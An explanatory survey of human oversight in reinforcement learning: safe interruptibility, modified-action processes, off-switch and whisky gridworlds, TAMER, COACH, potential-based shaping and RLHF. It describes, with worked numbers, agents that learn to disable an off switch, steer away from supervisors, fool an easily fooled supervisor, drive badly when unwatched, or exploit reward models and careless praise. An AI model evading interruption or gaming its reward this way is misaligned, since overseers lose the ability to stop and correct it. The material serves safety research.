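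- Q-learning on proposed actions treats being stopped as one of the things that can happen when the agent drives on. Driving on is then worth 5, and the short road 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

Only the Q-learner that stores executed actions takes the short road, while the other two learners take the longer way around. Sarsa would avoid any supervisor who stopped it more than 19% of the time, because 9 × (1 − 0.19) = 7.29.

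An agent that ignores the supervisor takes the short road expecting 9 but collects 4.5 on average, less than it would get by going round. A designer might still prefer this agent, because one that goes round has learned to escape supervision.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, use a warehouse robot to illustrate the problem. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors and sort. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce another bias.

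Their solution is to model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy and leave the environment as it was. In state s, the agent follows

executed policy = θ I(s) × (interruption policy) + [1 − θ I(s)] × (agent's own policy)

I(s) is the probability that the scheme calls for an interruption in state s, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. The interruption policy might make the robot stop moving or step back from a cliff.

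An agent is *safely interruptible* if θ can rise towards 1 while the agent's own policy still converges to the one that would be best without interruptions. For every possible I and every interruption policy, there must be some schedule for θ that allows this. After any number of interruptions, such an agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

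Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property in a finite environment where the agent can get from any state to any other. Its update takes the maximum over next actions, so it doesn't matter who chose the next action. Sarsa lacks the property because it learns the value of the interrupted behaviour. It gains the property if its update draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the one that was executed. On the short road, this "Safe Sarsa" also reaches a value of 9 once it has stopped exploring.

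The guarantee requires θ to stay below 1 during learning, because a supervisor who always stops the agent at the same point prevents it from learning what happens after that point. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t counts steps and c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 14% of attempts to interrupt would still fail after 1,000 steps, 7% after a million and 5% after a billion. Another schedule counts visits to each state, and with c = 1 its failure rate falls to 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. A smaller c makes interruptions more reliable from the start but gives the agent less experience of what happens when it isn't stopped.

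That is tolerable for a robot in the rain but a poor trade-off for one beside lava, where a single failed override causes the accident the supervisor was there to prevent. The theorem therefore suits interruptions for convenience or maintenance better than it suits the vetting of catastrophic actions.

Designers may also want an agent to plan around some interruptions. For example, a robot that shuts down at 2 a.m. every night should first put down whatever it is carrying. Orseau and Armstrong leave this case open and suspect that it needs a completely different solution. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead extends the definition of safe interruptibility to several agents that learn at the same time.

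### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this framework. A *modified-action Markov decision process* is an ordinary decision process with one addition, the function

P_A(a | π, s)

P_A gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, P_A is π(a | s). The function takes the whole policy as input, so it can describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting the agent proceed. It can also describe worn motors that no longer carry out every command.

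Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives that learning algorithms pursue:

- *Reward maximisation* judges a whole policy by the total reward it collects. Evolution strategies, which try out variants of a policy and favour those that score well, work this way.
- *Bellman optimality* is the objective of Q-learning: Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max Q(s′,a′)], where R is the expected reward and E the average over possible next states. P_A appears nowhere in it.
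- *Virtual policy value* replaces the maximum with the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy, as in Safe Sarsa.
- *Empirical policy value* uses the action that was executed, as in Sarsa on executed actions.

All four lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary decision process, but under overrides they can lead to three different policies. For example, suppose the agent on the short road can also creep past the post, which earns 9 and which the supervisor always allows. Driving on still earns 10, and the supervisor still stops it half the time.

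| Objective | What the agent does | Value it expects | Value it collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Short road, proposes driving on | 9 | 4.5 |
| Virtual policy value | Short road, proposes driving on | 9 | 4.5 |
| Empirical policy value | Long road | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Reward maximisation | Short road, creeps past | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Under empirical policy value, the agent accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores them at the current one. At the post, it compares 10 for driving on with 9 for creeping and would propose driving on, because each estimate is for an action that has already gone through. At the start of the road, the estimate includes the stops, so the agent goes round.

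Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can evade an override. It can steer towards states with less supervision, or adjust its proposals so that they don't trigger the supervisor. Reward maximisation encourages both, empirical policy value encourages only steering, and the other two objectives encourage neither. Adjusting proposals is harmless in the example, since creeping is presumably what the supervisor wants. But reward maximisation would also encourage an agent to propose whatever looks acceptable to an easily fooled supervisor.

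They derive these incentives from causal diagrams. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) questions how reliable such diagrams are, because one diagram can describe two systems with different incentives. The paper redraws the modified-action process to make clear that the agent cannot see an override before it decides, although training can still adapt its policy to the way overrides work. It also concludes that the diagrams are trustworthy only if the rules governing everything except the agent's decisions don't adapt. A human supervisor who changes habits in response to the agent breaks that condition. The convergence proofs use no diagrams, so this criticism doesn't affect them.

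### When the learner converges

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the true values of the underlying process, as if there were no overrides. The proofs cover learners that keep a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Rewards must be bounded, and the step size must shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/n on the nth update of an entry. Virtual Sarsa must also gradually stop exploring.

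The demanding requirement is the familiar one that the agent keep trying every action in every state. If a person overrides an action the agent proposes, the agent hasn't tried that action, so random exploration may not be enough.

Empirical Sarsa also requires that a stable solution exist, and Langlois and Everitt construct a case without one. In a single state, action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2, while action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the agent's policy is certain to choose action 3. With γ = 0.9, action 3 is worth at least 2.8 as long as the agent sometimes chooses something else, so the agent should always choose it. Once it does, the override takes effect and the value of action 3 falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. Action 1 is then better, so the agent switches to it and the override stops. A person who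 steps in only when a bad behavior has become fixed could set off a similar cycle.

### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests these predictions in two small gridworlds. In the first, the agent walks through a warehouse corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. Half the time, one square of the corridor interrupts the agent and holds it there until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. The agent loses only 4 points by taking the detour, so an agent that maximises its reward will press the button, which the designers don't want it to do.

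In the second gridworld, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50. After drinking it, 90% of the agent's moves are random, so it struggles to reach the gold. Here the designers want the agent to foresee the change to its actions and walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt ran four tabular or black-box learners on slightly modified versions of both:

| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
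|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

None of them behaves well in both. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa also moved back and forth between strategies on the off-switch task, probably because the step size was fixed.

The pattern follows from the theory, because a supervisor who replaces the learner's actions and a drink that randomises them are the same kind of event to the learner. A learner that ignores overrides will therefore also ignore damage that alters its actions. If the supervisor on the short road is replaced with a pothole that jams the accelerator half the time, and each jam is stored as an executed "stop", a Q-learning agent still values the road at 9 and keeps driving into the pothole.

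The designer can avoid this problem by having the learner record different actions for different causes. If it stores the executed action after an interruption and the proposed action after drinking, Q-learning leaves the switch alone and avoids the whisky. This requires someone to know in advance which changes are supervision and which are damage, and the system to detect which has happened. Langlois and Everitt add that the method fails when the override depends on more of the policy than the agent's choice in the current state.

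### Why on-policy versus off-policy does not settle it

Leike and colleagues attributed their results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. This explanation fits Q-learning and ordinary Sarsa, but virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides. In the two-road example, Q-learning that stores proposed actions is still off-policy, yet it takes the detour.

Leike and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning. It ignored the off switch as predicted, but only after they changed the program to update on the executed action instead of the proposed one. They also turned off Rainbow's standard multi-step updates, which add up the rewards from several consecutive steps. With three-step updates, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

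On the short road, for example, a two-step update from the start adds the first reward, 0, to the discounted second reward, which is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so a Q-learner that stores only executed actions now avoids the supervisor. The estimate now directly includes the rewards that follow an override, because the maximum no longer excludes them. Multi-step updates are common because they speed up learning, so a designer could lose safe interruptibility by making a routine change to the settings.

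Policy-gradient methods make an action more or less likely according to the rewards that followed it. When they use complete returns, they also credit the short road with 4.5. A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method, did learn to press the button in Leike and colleagues' experiments. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, fits none of their four objectives. Their test had three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and an override that favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning kept proposing the best action and earned −0.46 on average, while the evolution strategy mostly proposed the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals almost evenly between the best and the middle action and earned −0.54, which was worse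 than ignoring the override. They leave a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

### What a penalty adds

On square 33, a penalty for the blocked action, stepping right, lowers only that action's estimated value. Q-learning values a square by its best action, so the penalty doesn't lower the value of the square itself.

On the original short road, where the agent can't creep, driving on is the only way to earn anything, so a penalty for being stopped also lowers the value of taking the road. If the agent loses 1 point at each stop, driving on is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5, and the road is worth 4.05. Storing both the executed action and the penalised proposal gives the same result, so the Q-learner that used to ignore the supervisor now goes round. A penalty therefore undoes safe interruptibility wherever the agent has no good alternative that the supervisor would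 allow.

Whether an override should carry a penalty depends on why the person stepped in. The penalty is useful if the robot's action was wrong, but if the person stopped it only because it was raining, the robot learns that fetching boxes is a mistake. A single stop button doesn't distinguish these cases, so the operator needs some way to mark which one applies.

In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022), a supervising program watches a learning driver, and each intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1. The agent receives no other reward, so, as in RLIF, it learns to put off the next intervention. With γ = 0.99, an intervention 10 steps away (one second at the system's 10 decisions per second) is worth −0.90, and one 100 steps away is worth −0.37. Ending the episode also means the agent doesn't have to account for what happens after another controller takes over. The method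 is sound if the supervisor misses nothing, because safe driving is then the only way to avoid the penalty. If the supervisor were a person who sometimes looked away, the agent could also avoid the penalty by driving badly while unwatched.

The size of the penalty matters when a safety filter replaces different unsafe proposals with the same safe action, because the resulting action doesn't show how unsafe each proposal was. Suppose the filter limits steering to 10 degrees and the agent proposes 12 or 30. A fixed penalty lowers the reward equally for both. A penalty of 0.1 per degree of correction subtracts 0.2 for 12 degrees and 2 for 30, so the learner is penalized less as its proposals get closer to the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including some on real quadrotors, in which proportional penalties often did better than fixed penalties or none.

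They also compare two ways of building the filter into a deep learner. The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the learner stores the actions it proposed, or as the last layer of the policy. Under mild assumptions, both designs have the same best achievable values. The loss of information does more harm when the filter is part of the policy, because the learning signal can then vanish completely. A suitable penalty can close or reverse this gap. Accounting for the filter does no harm in either design as long as the filter stays in place after training.

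### When the supervisor leaves

Human supervisors often leave, and what the agent does then depends on how its overrides were recorded. An agent that stored its overridden proposals without a penalty rates stepping into the lava as highly as a safe move, and may well do it. An agent that stored them with a penalty has a low estimate for that step. A table keeps that estimate until the agent tries the step again, but a neural network may lose it, as Saunders and colleagues found when their agents had to rely on penalties alone.

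An agent that has learned to avoid supervision keeps avoiding the same choices after the supervision ends. In the two-road example, the short road is now worth 9, but Sarsa's estimate is still 4.5. With a step size of 0.1, the agent needs 10 unsupervised trips down the short road to raise that estimate above 7.29. If it picks a road at random one time in ten, it takes the short road in about 5% of episodes, so those 10 trips take around 200 episodes.

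The Q-learner that ignored the supervisor already values the short road at 9, but that value may be wrong if the person sees things that the agent doesn't, as people often do. The theory assumes that the result of an action depends only on the state and the action, whoever chose it. Suppose the road is icy half the time, the agent cannot see ice, and driving on gives a reward of −30 on an icy day. The supervisor stops exactly those trips. Every time driving on goes through, it gives a reward of 10, so the agent again values the short road at 9. Without the supervisor, the short road is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30) = −9. Storing executed actions does not help here, because the person uses information the agent lacks to decide which results the agent sees. The agent would need that information in its own observations, or some experience of icy trips, perhaps in simulation.

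### Deep networks and language models

The evidence from deep learning is limited. Leike and colleagues trained small networks (two layers of 100 units) for a million steps on grids of at most 10 × 10 squares. They ran each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of runs. The results match the tabular theory in the off-switch and whisky tests, but only with the adjustments to Rainbow.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) later used the same two gridworlds to test language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash planned routes, reviewed the results and rewrote a short set of rules for the next attempt. Some versions also received an unexplained warning whenever an action was dangerous.

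Without warnings, Claude took the 12-step route over the button instead of the 8-step route past the interruption. After reflecting only on its rewards, it avoided the whisky. It therefore behaved like the evolution strategy, which plans around changes to its actions regardless of their source. But Claude also took the route over the button when it could not reflect, so it cannot have learned this from the interruptions.

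With warnings, the model left the button alone and avoided the whisky. One rule it wrote was "Zero-step failures are environmental, not plan errors." In effect, this rule excludes interruptions from the model's assessment of its plans, much as Q-learning's update keeps them out of what it learns. However, the warnings had pointed directly at the button, so the model didn't have to work out for itself that interruptions should be treated differently from damage. Gemini's results on the off switch were too erratic to interpret, partly because each run had only three rounds of three episodes and many episodes ended in an interruption.

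The models' weights stayed fixed, and all the learning took place in the written rules. The experiment therefore doesn't test the theorems of Orseau and Armstrong or of Langlois and Everitt, which remain untested on language-model agents that learn by reinforcement while people override them. Developers often train such agents with policy-gradient methods, for which the theory is least useful.

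## The person corrects the reward while the agent keeps acting

Under reward correction, the agent takes every action, and the person then tells it whether what it did was good or bad, usually by pressing a button. Many more people can do this than can demonstrate a task.

Feedback given after an act cannot stop that act, as the lava grid showed. It can only make the mistake less likely next time, and even that is uncertain, because the agents that Saunders and colleagues penalised without blocking kept causing catastrophes. The design therefore suits tasks in which a single mistake does little harm.

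How much the agent learns from being told "good" or "bad" depends on how it interprets the signal. It can treat the signal as a reward to predict, as a comment on its current behaviour, or as evidence about which action is right.

### Praise as a reward to predict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A TAMER agent ignores any reward from the environment. It learns a model Ĥ(s,a) that predicts the signal h a person will give for action a in state s, and it picks the action with the highest prediction. If the model is a table with one entry per state-action pair, the update is

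Ĥ(s,a) ← Ĥ(s,a) + η [h − Ĥ(s,a)]

This is the Q-learning update with γ = 0. The agent can ignore the future because the person is supposed to have considered it already. Someone who sees the agent turn into a dead end presses "bad" without waiting for it to reach the wall. In the three-cell column, a person who says "good" after each downward step teaches the agent all three moves in one episode, whereas Q-learning needed three episodes to pass the reward back to the first cell.

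When the person presses nothing, the agent leaves its model unchanged, since the person may have looked away or be satisfied. Knox and Stone also found that the agent seldom needs random exploration. Each "bad" lowers the prediction for an action until some other action looks better, so the person steers the exploration.

TAMER depends on the person judging each action by its later consequences. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues trained a TAMER agent in a 10 × 10 grid with feedback equal to the immediate reward, and the agent performed badly. If a person praises only the final step into the goal, a TAMER agent doesn't learn which earlier steps lead there.

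People also need time to react, and a fast agent has moved on by the time they press the button. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over several recent steps. The designer specifies how likely each delay is, and a step's share of the credit is the probability that the person was reacting to it:

credit for a step = probability that the delay falls within that step's time interval

In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the person presses the button just as a step ends, the credit works out as follows:

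| When the step took place | Part of the interval within 0.2 to 0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s before the press | None | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s before | 0.10 s | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s before | 0.15 s | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s before | 0.15 s | 37.5% |

The agent adds up its predictions for these steps, weighted by credit, and compares the total with the signal. It then corrects each prediction in proportion to the step's credit. If all the predictions start at zero, η is 1 and the person presses "good" (+1), the predictions become 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Some of that praise probably goes to steps the person didn't mean to praise, but over many presses the steps they did mean should receive more of it.

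Agents trained with TAMER from human feedback learned quickly, but their performance levelled off fairly low. Nine people trained Tetris agents using two keys, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The best comparable learner that also updated after every move needed 120 games to reach 50 lines per game. Methods that search over whole policies eventually cleared more than 300,000 lines per game, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, TAMER beat a well-tuned Sarsa learner for the first five episodes, and then Sarsa caught up.

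An agent can become better at a task than the person training it. *Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the simple model with a deep network and had nine people train agents to play Atari Bowling from the screen image. The agents' average score passed their trainers' after 7 minutes and an expert player's after 15.

### Praise as a comment on current behaviour

TAMER assumes that a given action in a given state deserves the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing some green squares. In the first two episodes, the dog either walked straight through the green squares, took a permitted but roundabout route, or took the best route. In the third episode, every dog took the roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50,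 people rated the first step of that episode as follows:

| What the dog had done before | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Taken the roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Taken the best route | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it when it wasn't. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore read feedback as an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

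A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the agent's current policy, and V(s) is the average value of the actions that this policy would choose in state s. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 6 and 2. While the agent nearly always picks the worst one, V(s) is about 2, so the middle action has an advantage of about 4 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to pick the best action, V(s) is about 10 and the middle action has an advantage of about −4. The best action's advantage has by then shrunk to about zero, which fits earlier observations that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, although tiredness may also explain the decline.

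Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no model of the person. It applies each signal f directly to the policy's parameters θ:

change in θ = η × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

π(s,a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, and the gradient ∇π(s,a) is the change in θ that raises this probability fastest. A "good" therefore makes the action more likely, a "bad" makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s,a) makes up for the fact that the agent takes probable actions more often and so receives more feedback on them. If the signals equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum.

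One of the researchers used COACH to train a wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. COACH applied each of the trainer's signals to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, and more weakly to the actions before that. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three of the five but kept forgetting what it had learned.

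Weak praise could make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues first used a rapid burst of rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. Suppose the model predicted a reward of 4 for staying and 3 for moving, with η = 0.5. A single reward of 1 changes the prediction for staying to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5, which is less than 3. In COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

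COACH's guarantee requires exact advantages, which the person could give only if they knew the agent's policy. In practice, they can only estimate the policy from what they see the agent do. Shah and colleagues point out that COACH also leaves out the discount factor, which matters if the person gives ordinary rewards instead of advantages. In their example, one path gives 4 and then 10, and the other gives 10 immediately. With γ = 0.5, the first path is worth only 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, but COACH still ranks it higher because its undiscounted rewards add up to 14. Their corrected version multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges, though possibly to a local optimum, when the feedback consists of rewards, advantages, or a 1 for each action the person would have chosen and a 0 for any other.

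### Praise as evidence that an action is right

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, avoid turning feedback into a number to maximise. They treat each "right" or "wrong" as a piece of evidence from someone who makes mistakes. If the person labels actions correctly with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, then

probability that the action is right = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

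If a person is correct 80% of the time and has given an action two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. A difference of one gives 0.80, and no difference gives 0.50. Only the difference matters, so twelve "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones give the same probability as two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones. If C is 0.5, the person is guessing, and the probability stays at 0.5 whatever they press.

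The agent also learns from the environment's reward, from which it estimates how likely each action is to be the best. It combines this estimate with the one from the person's labels by multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the products to add up to 1. Suppose the agent's own experience gives one action a 30% chance of being the best and the only alternative 70%, while the person's labels give 94% and 6%. The products are 0.28 and 0.04, so the agent picks the first action 87% of the time. As the agent's own experience favors one action more strongly, the person's labels affect its choice less.

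The formula assumes that the person's errors are independent, but people who misunderstand something tend to repeat the same mistake. If C is 0.8 and a mistaken person labels a good action "wrong" five times, the formula puts the chance that the action is good at 0.1%. Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a program as the teacher, which made errors at random, so their results don't show what happens when errors repeat. The designer must also supply C. Griffith and colleagues left delayed feedback for later work.

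### Adding human feedback to the environment's reward

When a task has a programmed reward as well as a human trainer, it would be wasteful to ignore either. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and the programmed reward as poor in information but flawless, since it defines the task. They took models Ĥ that people had already trained with TAMER and tried eight ways to use them in an ordinary reinforcement learner. Three of these show the main options:

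| Method | Rule | What the person's feedback changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding to the reward | R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + w × Ĥ(s,a) | The rewards from which the agent learns its values |
| Biasing the choice of action | Pick the action with the highest Q(s,a) + w × Ĥ(s,a) | The agent's choice, but not its update rule |
| Sharing control | With probability p, pick the action with the highest Ĥ(s,a); otherwise let the agent choose | Who makes the choice on a given step |

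Knox and Stone multiplied w or p by 0.98 after every episode, so the human model had about 13% of its original influence after 100 episodes. Suppose the agent values going left at 5 and going right at 4, while the human model gives −1 for left and +1 for right. With w = 1, biasing changes these values to 4 and 5, so the agent goes right. If its own values stay the same, it switches to left after 35 episodes, when w first drops below 0.5.

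Biasing and control sharing treat the feedback as advice about what to do now, so mistaken praise can't enter the agent's values as reward. In Knox and Stone's experiments, it could still affect those values indirectly because the agents learned with a version of Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm. This distortion fades as w or p decreases. Adding feedback to the reward is simpler and works with any learning algorithm, but it changes the task for as long as the feedback continues.

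### How careless praise goes wrong

Suppose a person wants to help an agent reach a goal worth 3. They give +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away, with γ = 0.9. An agent standing next to the goal can finish immediately and earn 1 + 3 = 4. It can also step back and forth forever, earning 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is worth

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74

The agent therefore does better by never finishing. Raising the goal's reward to 4 would fix this case, since finishing would then be worth 5. But with γ = 0.99, stepping back and forth is worth about 49.7, so the goal's reward would have to be nearly 49.

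A well-known bicycle simulation had the same flaw. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The same praise does no harm to a TAMER agent, which compares 1 for the step towards the goal with 0 for the step back and finishes. It can cause problems when a learner adds up praise over time. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes VI-TAMER, a variant that plans ahead using the learned human reward and a γ close to 1. With no reward from the environment and γ = 0.9, such an agent would value finishing at 1 and stepping back and forth at 4.74, unless the designer handled the end of the episode specially.

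### Potential-based shaping

The remedy is to take the praise back when the agent undoes its progress. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so that it is 0 at the goal, −1 next to it and −2 one step further away. With γ = 0.9, the extra rewards near the goal are:

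| Move | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| From next to the goal into the goal | 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| From next to the goal to one step further away | 0.9 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.8 |
| From there back to next to the goal | 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1 |

Finishing still earns 3 + 1 = 4. Each trip back and forth is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19, and repeating it forever is worth 0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = 1, so the agent now does better by finishing.

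It is no coincidence that both strategies get exactly 1 from the shaping. Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first term on the right vanishes if the run goes on forever or ends in a state with a potential of zero. What is left, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started, so it cannot change which policy is best.

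In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the general result that if the extra reward has this form, the shaped task and the original task have the same optimal policies. They also proved that any other extra reward for transitions can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. A different form may still be safe in a particular environment, but the designer would have to know something about that environment to be sure.

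The theorem requires that the potential depend only on the state and stay fixed during training, and that the formula use the same γ as the agent. In tasks that never end, γ must be below 1 and the potential must be bounded. In tasks that end, the final states should have a potential of zero; otherwise the agent keeps a bonus that depends on where it finished. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach an end state.

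The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly the agent finds it or how many times it falls into lava while learning. The shaped action values are the original ones minus Φ(s). Wiewiora (2011) proves that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts its action values at Φ(s). Shaping therefore gives the agent a first guess at the action values, and a bad guess can slow learning.

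A person who presses "good" is usually reacting to an action, so their signals seldom have the required form. Knox and Stone convert them by using the highest value of Ĥ in each state as that state's potential, but their formula omits γ and so is exact only without discounting. People also change their minds, which can change the potential during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a 2012 extension of the theorem that allows such changes, as long as each state's potential is the one that applied when the agent was there. A system that replays old transitions can easily break this rule by updating the potential of the later state but not the earlier one.

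A more basic limit is that potential-based shaping can't correct a wrong reward, because it preserves the original task. If the programmed reward takes no account of scaring pedestrians, no potential will teach a delivery robot to give them more room if that slows the trip. A person who wants to change the agent's goal has to change the reward in a way that isn't potential-based, and must then watch for loops.

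### GUIDE: ten minutes of continuous feedback

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) studied an unusually large group of 50 people with no training in the tasks or algorithms. Each person guided agents in three games: bowling, finding a treasure in a maze, and chasing an opponent who hides in a maze. They rated the agent continuously by hovering a mouse over a scale, and the system simply added the rating at each step to the environment's reward. It assumed a fixed reaction time of 2 seconds for bowling and 1 second for the mazes, based on the researchers' own trials.

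After 10 minutes the person stopped rating, and a neural network that had learned to predict their ratings took over for another 10 minutes. Its role was much like the Blocker's, except that it only scored actions and couldn't stop them.

In the maze games, agents with human feedback succeeded up to 30 percentage points more often than the same learning algorithm without it, and reached the same level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, their success rate was also up to 40 points higher than that of an improved version of Deep TAMER. The methods differed little in Bowling. People who did better on cognitive tests, especially tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes, trained better agents.

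The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative than the one with Deep TAMER, because both GUIDE and the ordinary agent received the environment's reward, and only GUIDE also received human feedback. Deep TAMER learned from human feedback alone, so it did worse partly because it lacked the environment's reward. GUIDE does not use potential-based shaping, so it has no protection against careless praise. In the mazes, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching its target. Steady praise of +1 per step would cancel the time penalty and remove most of the reason to hurry. Episodes last at most 15 seconds, which limits how much an agent could gain from such praise, but a longer task might not have that limit.

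### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the delayed, batched form of reward correction, and developers use it widely to train language models. People typically compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers collect many such choices and fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a score r. The usual formula for turning scores into choices is

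probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / [1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)]

A response that scores 2 points higher should therefore win about 88% of comparisons. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the language model then writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm uses those scores to update the language model's weights.

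Like TAMER, RLHF replaces the person with a model of their judgement. But a TAMER trainer watches the current agent and can give negative feedback on new bad behaviour within a second. In RLHF, people may have judged responses from an earlier version of the language model weeks before, and nobody rates the new responses as training proceeds. If the language model starts producing a kind of response that the reward model scores too highly, training reinforces it, much as the Road Runner agent exploited the Blocker's mistakes. Developers therefore often penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, and some collect new comparisons and refit the reward model.

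A comparison also contains little detail. The reward model gives one score to a whole response, so it takes many examples to learn which parts people liked. Bahrpeyma classes RLHF as reward replacement rather than shaping, because the reward model's score replaces the task's reward instead of adding to it. The theorem of Ng and colleagues therefore doesn't apply, and there is no original reward to correct the reward model's errors.

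### Accept and reject decisions as reward

Some companies now learn from what users do instead of using paid raters. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain of Cursor described how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor released new versions several times a day so that the training data came from a recent policy. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, each cycle of collecting data and updating the model took 1.5 to 2 hours.

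The model has to learn when to stay silent as well as what to suggest, and it should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above some threshold q. A simple reward produces this behaviour: 1 − q for an accepted suggestion, −q for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

This is positive only when p is greater than q. With q = 0.25, a suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15.

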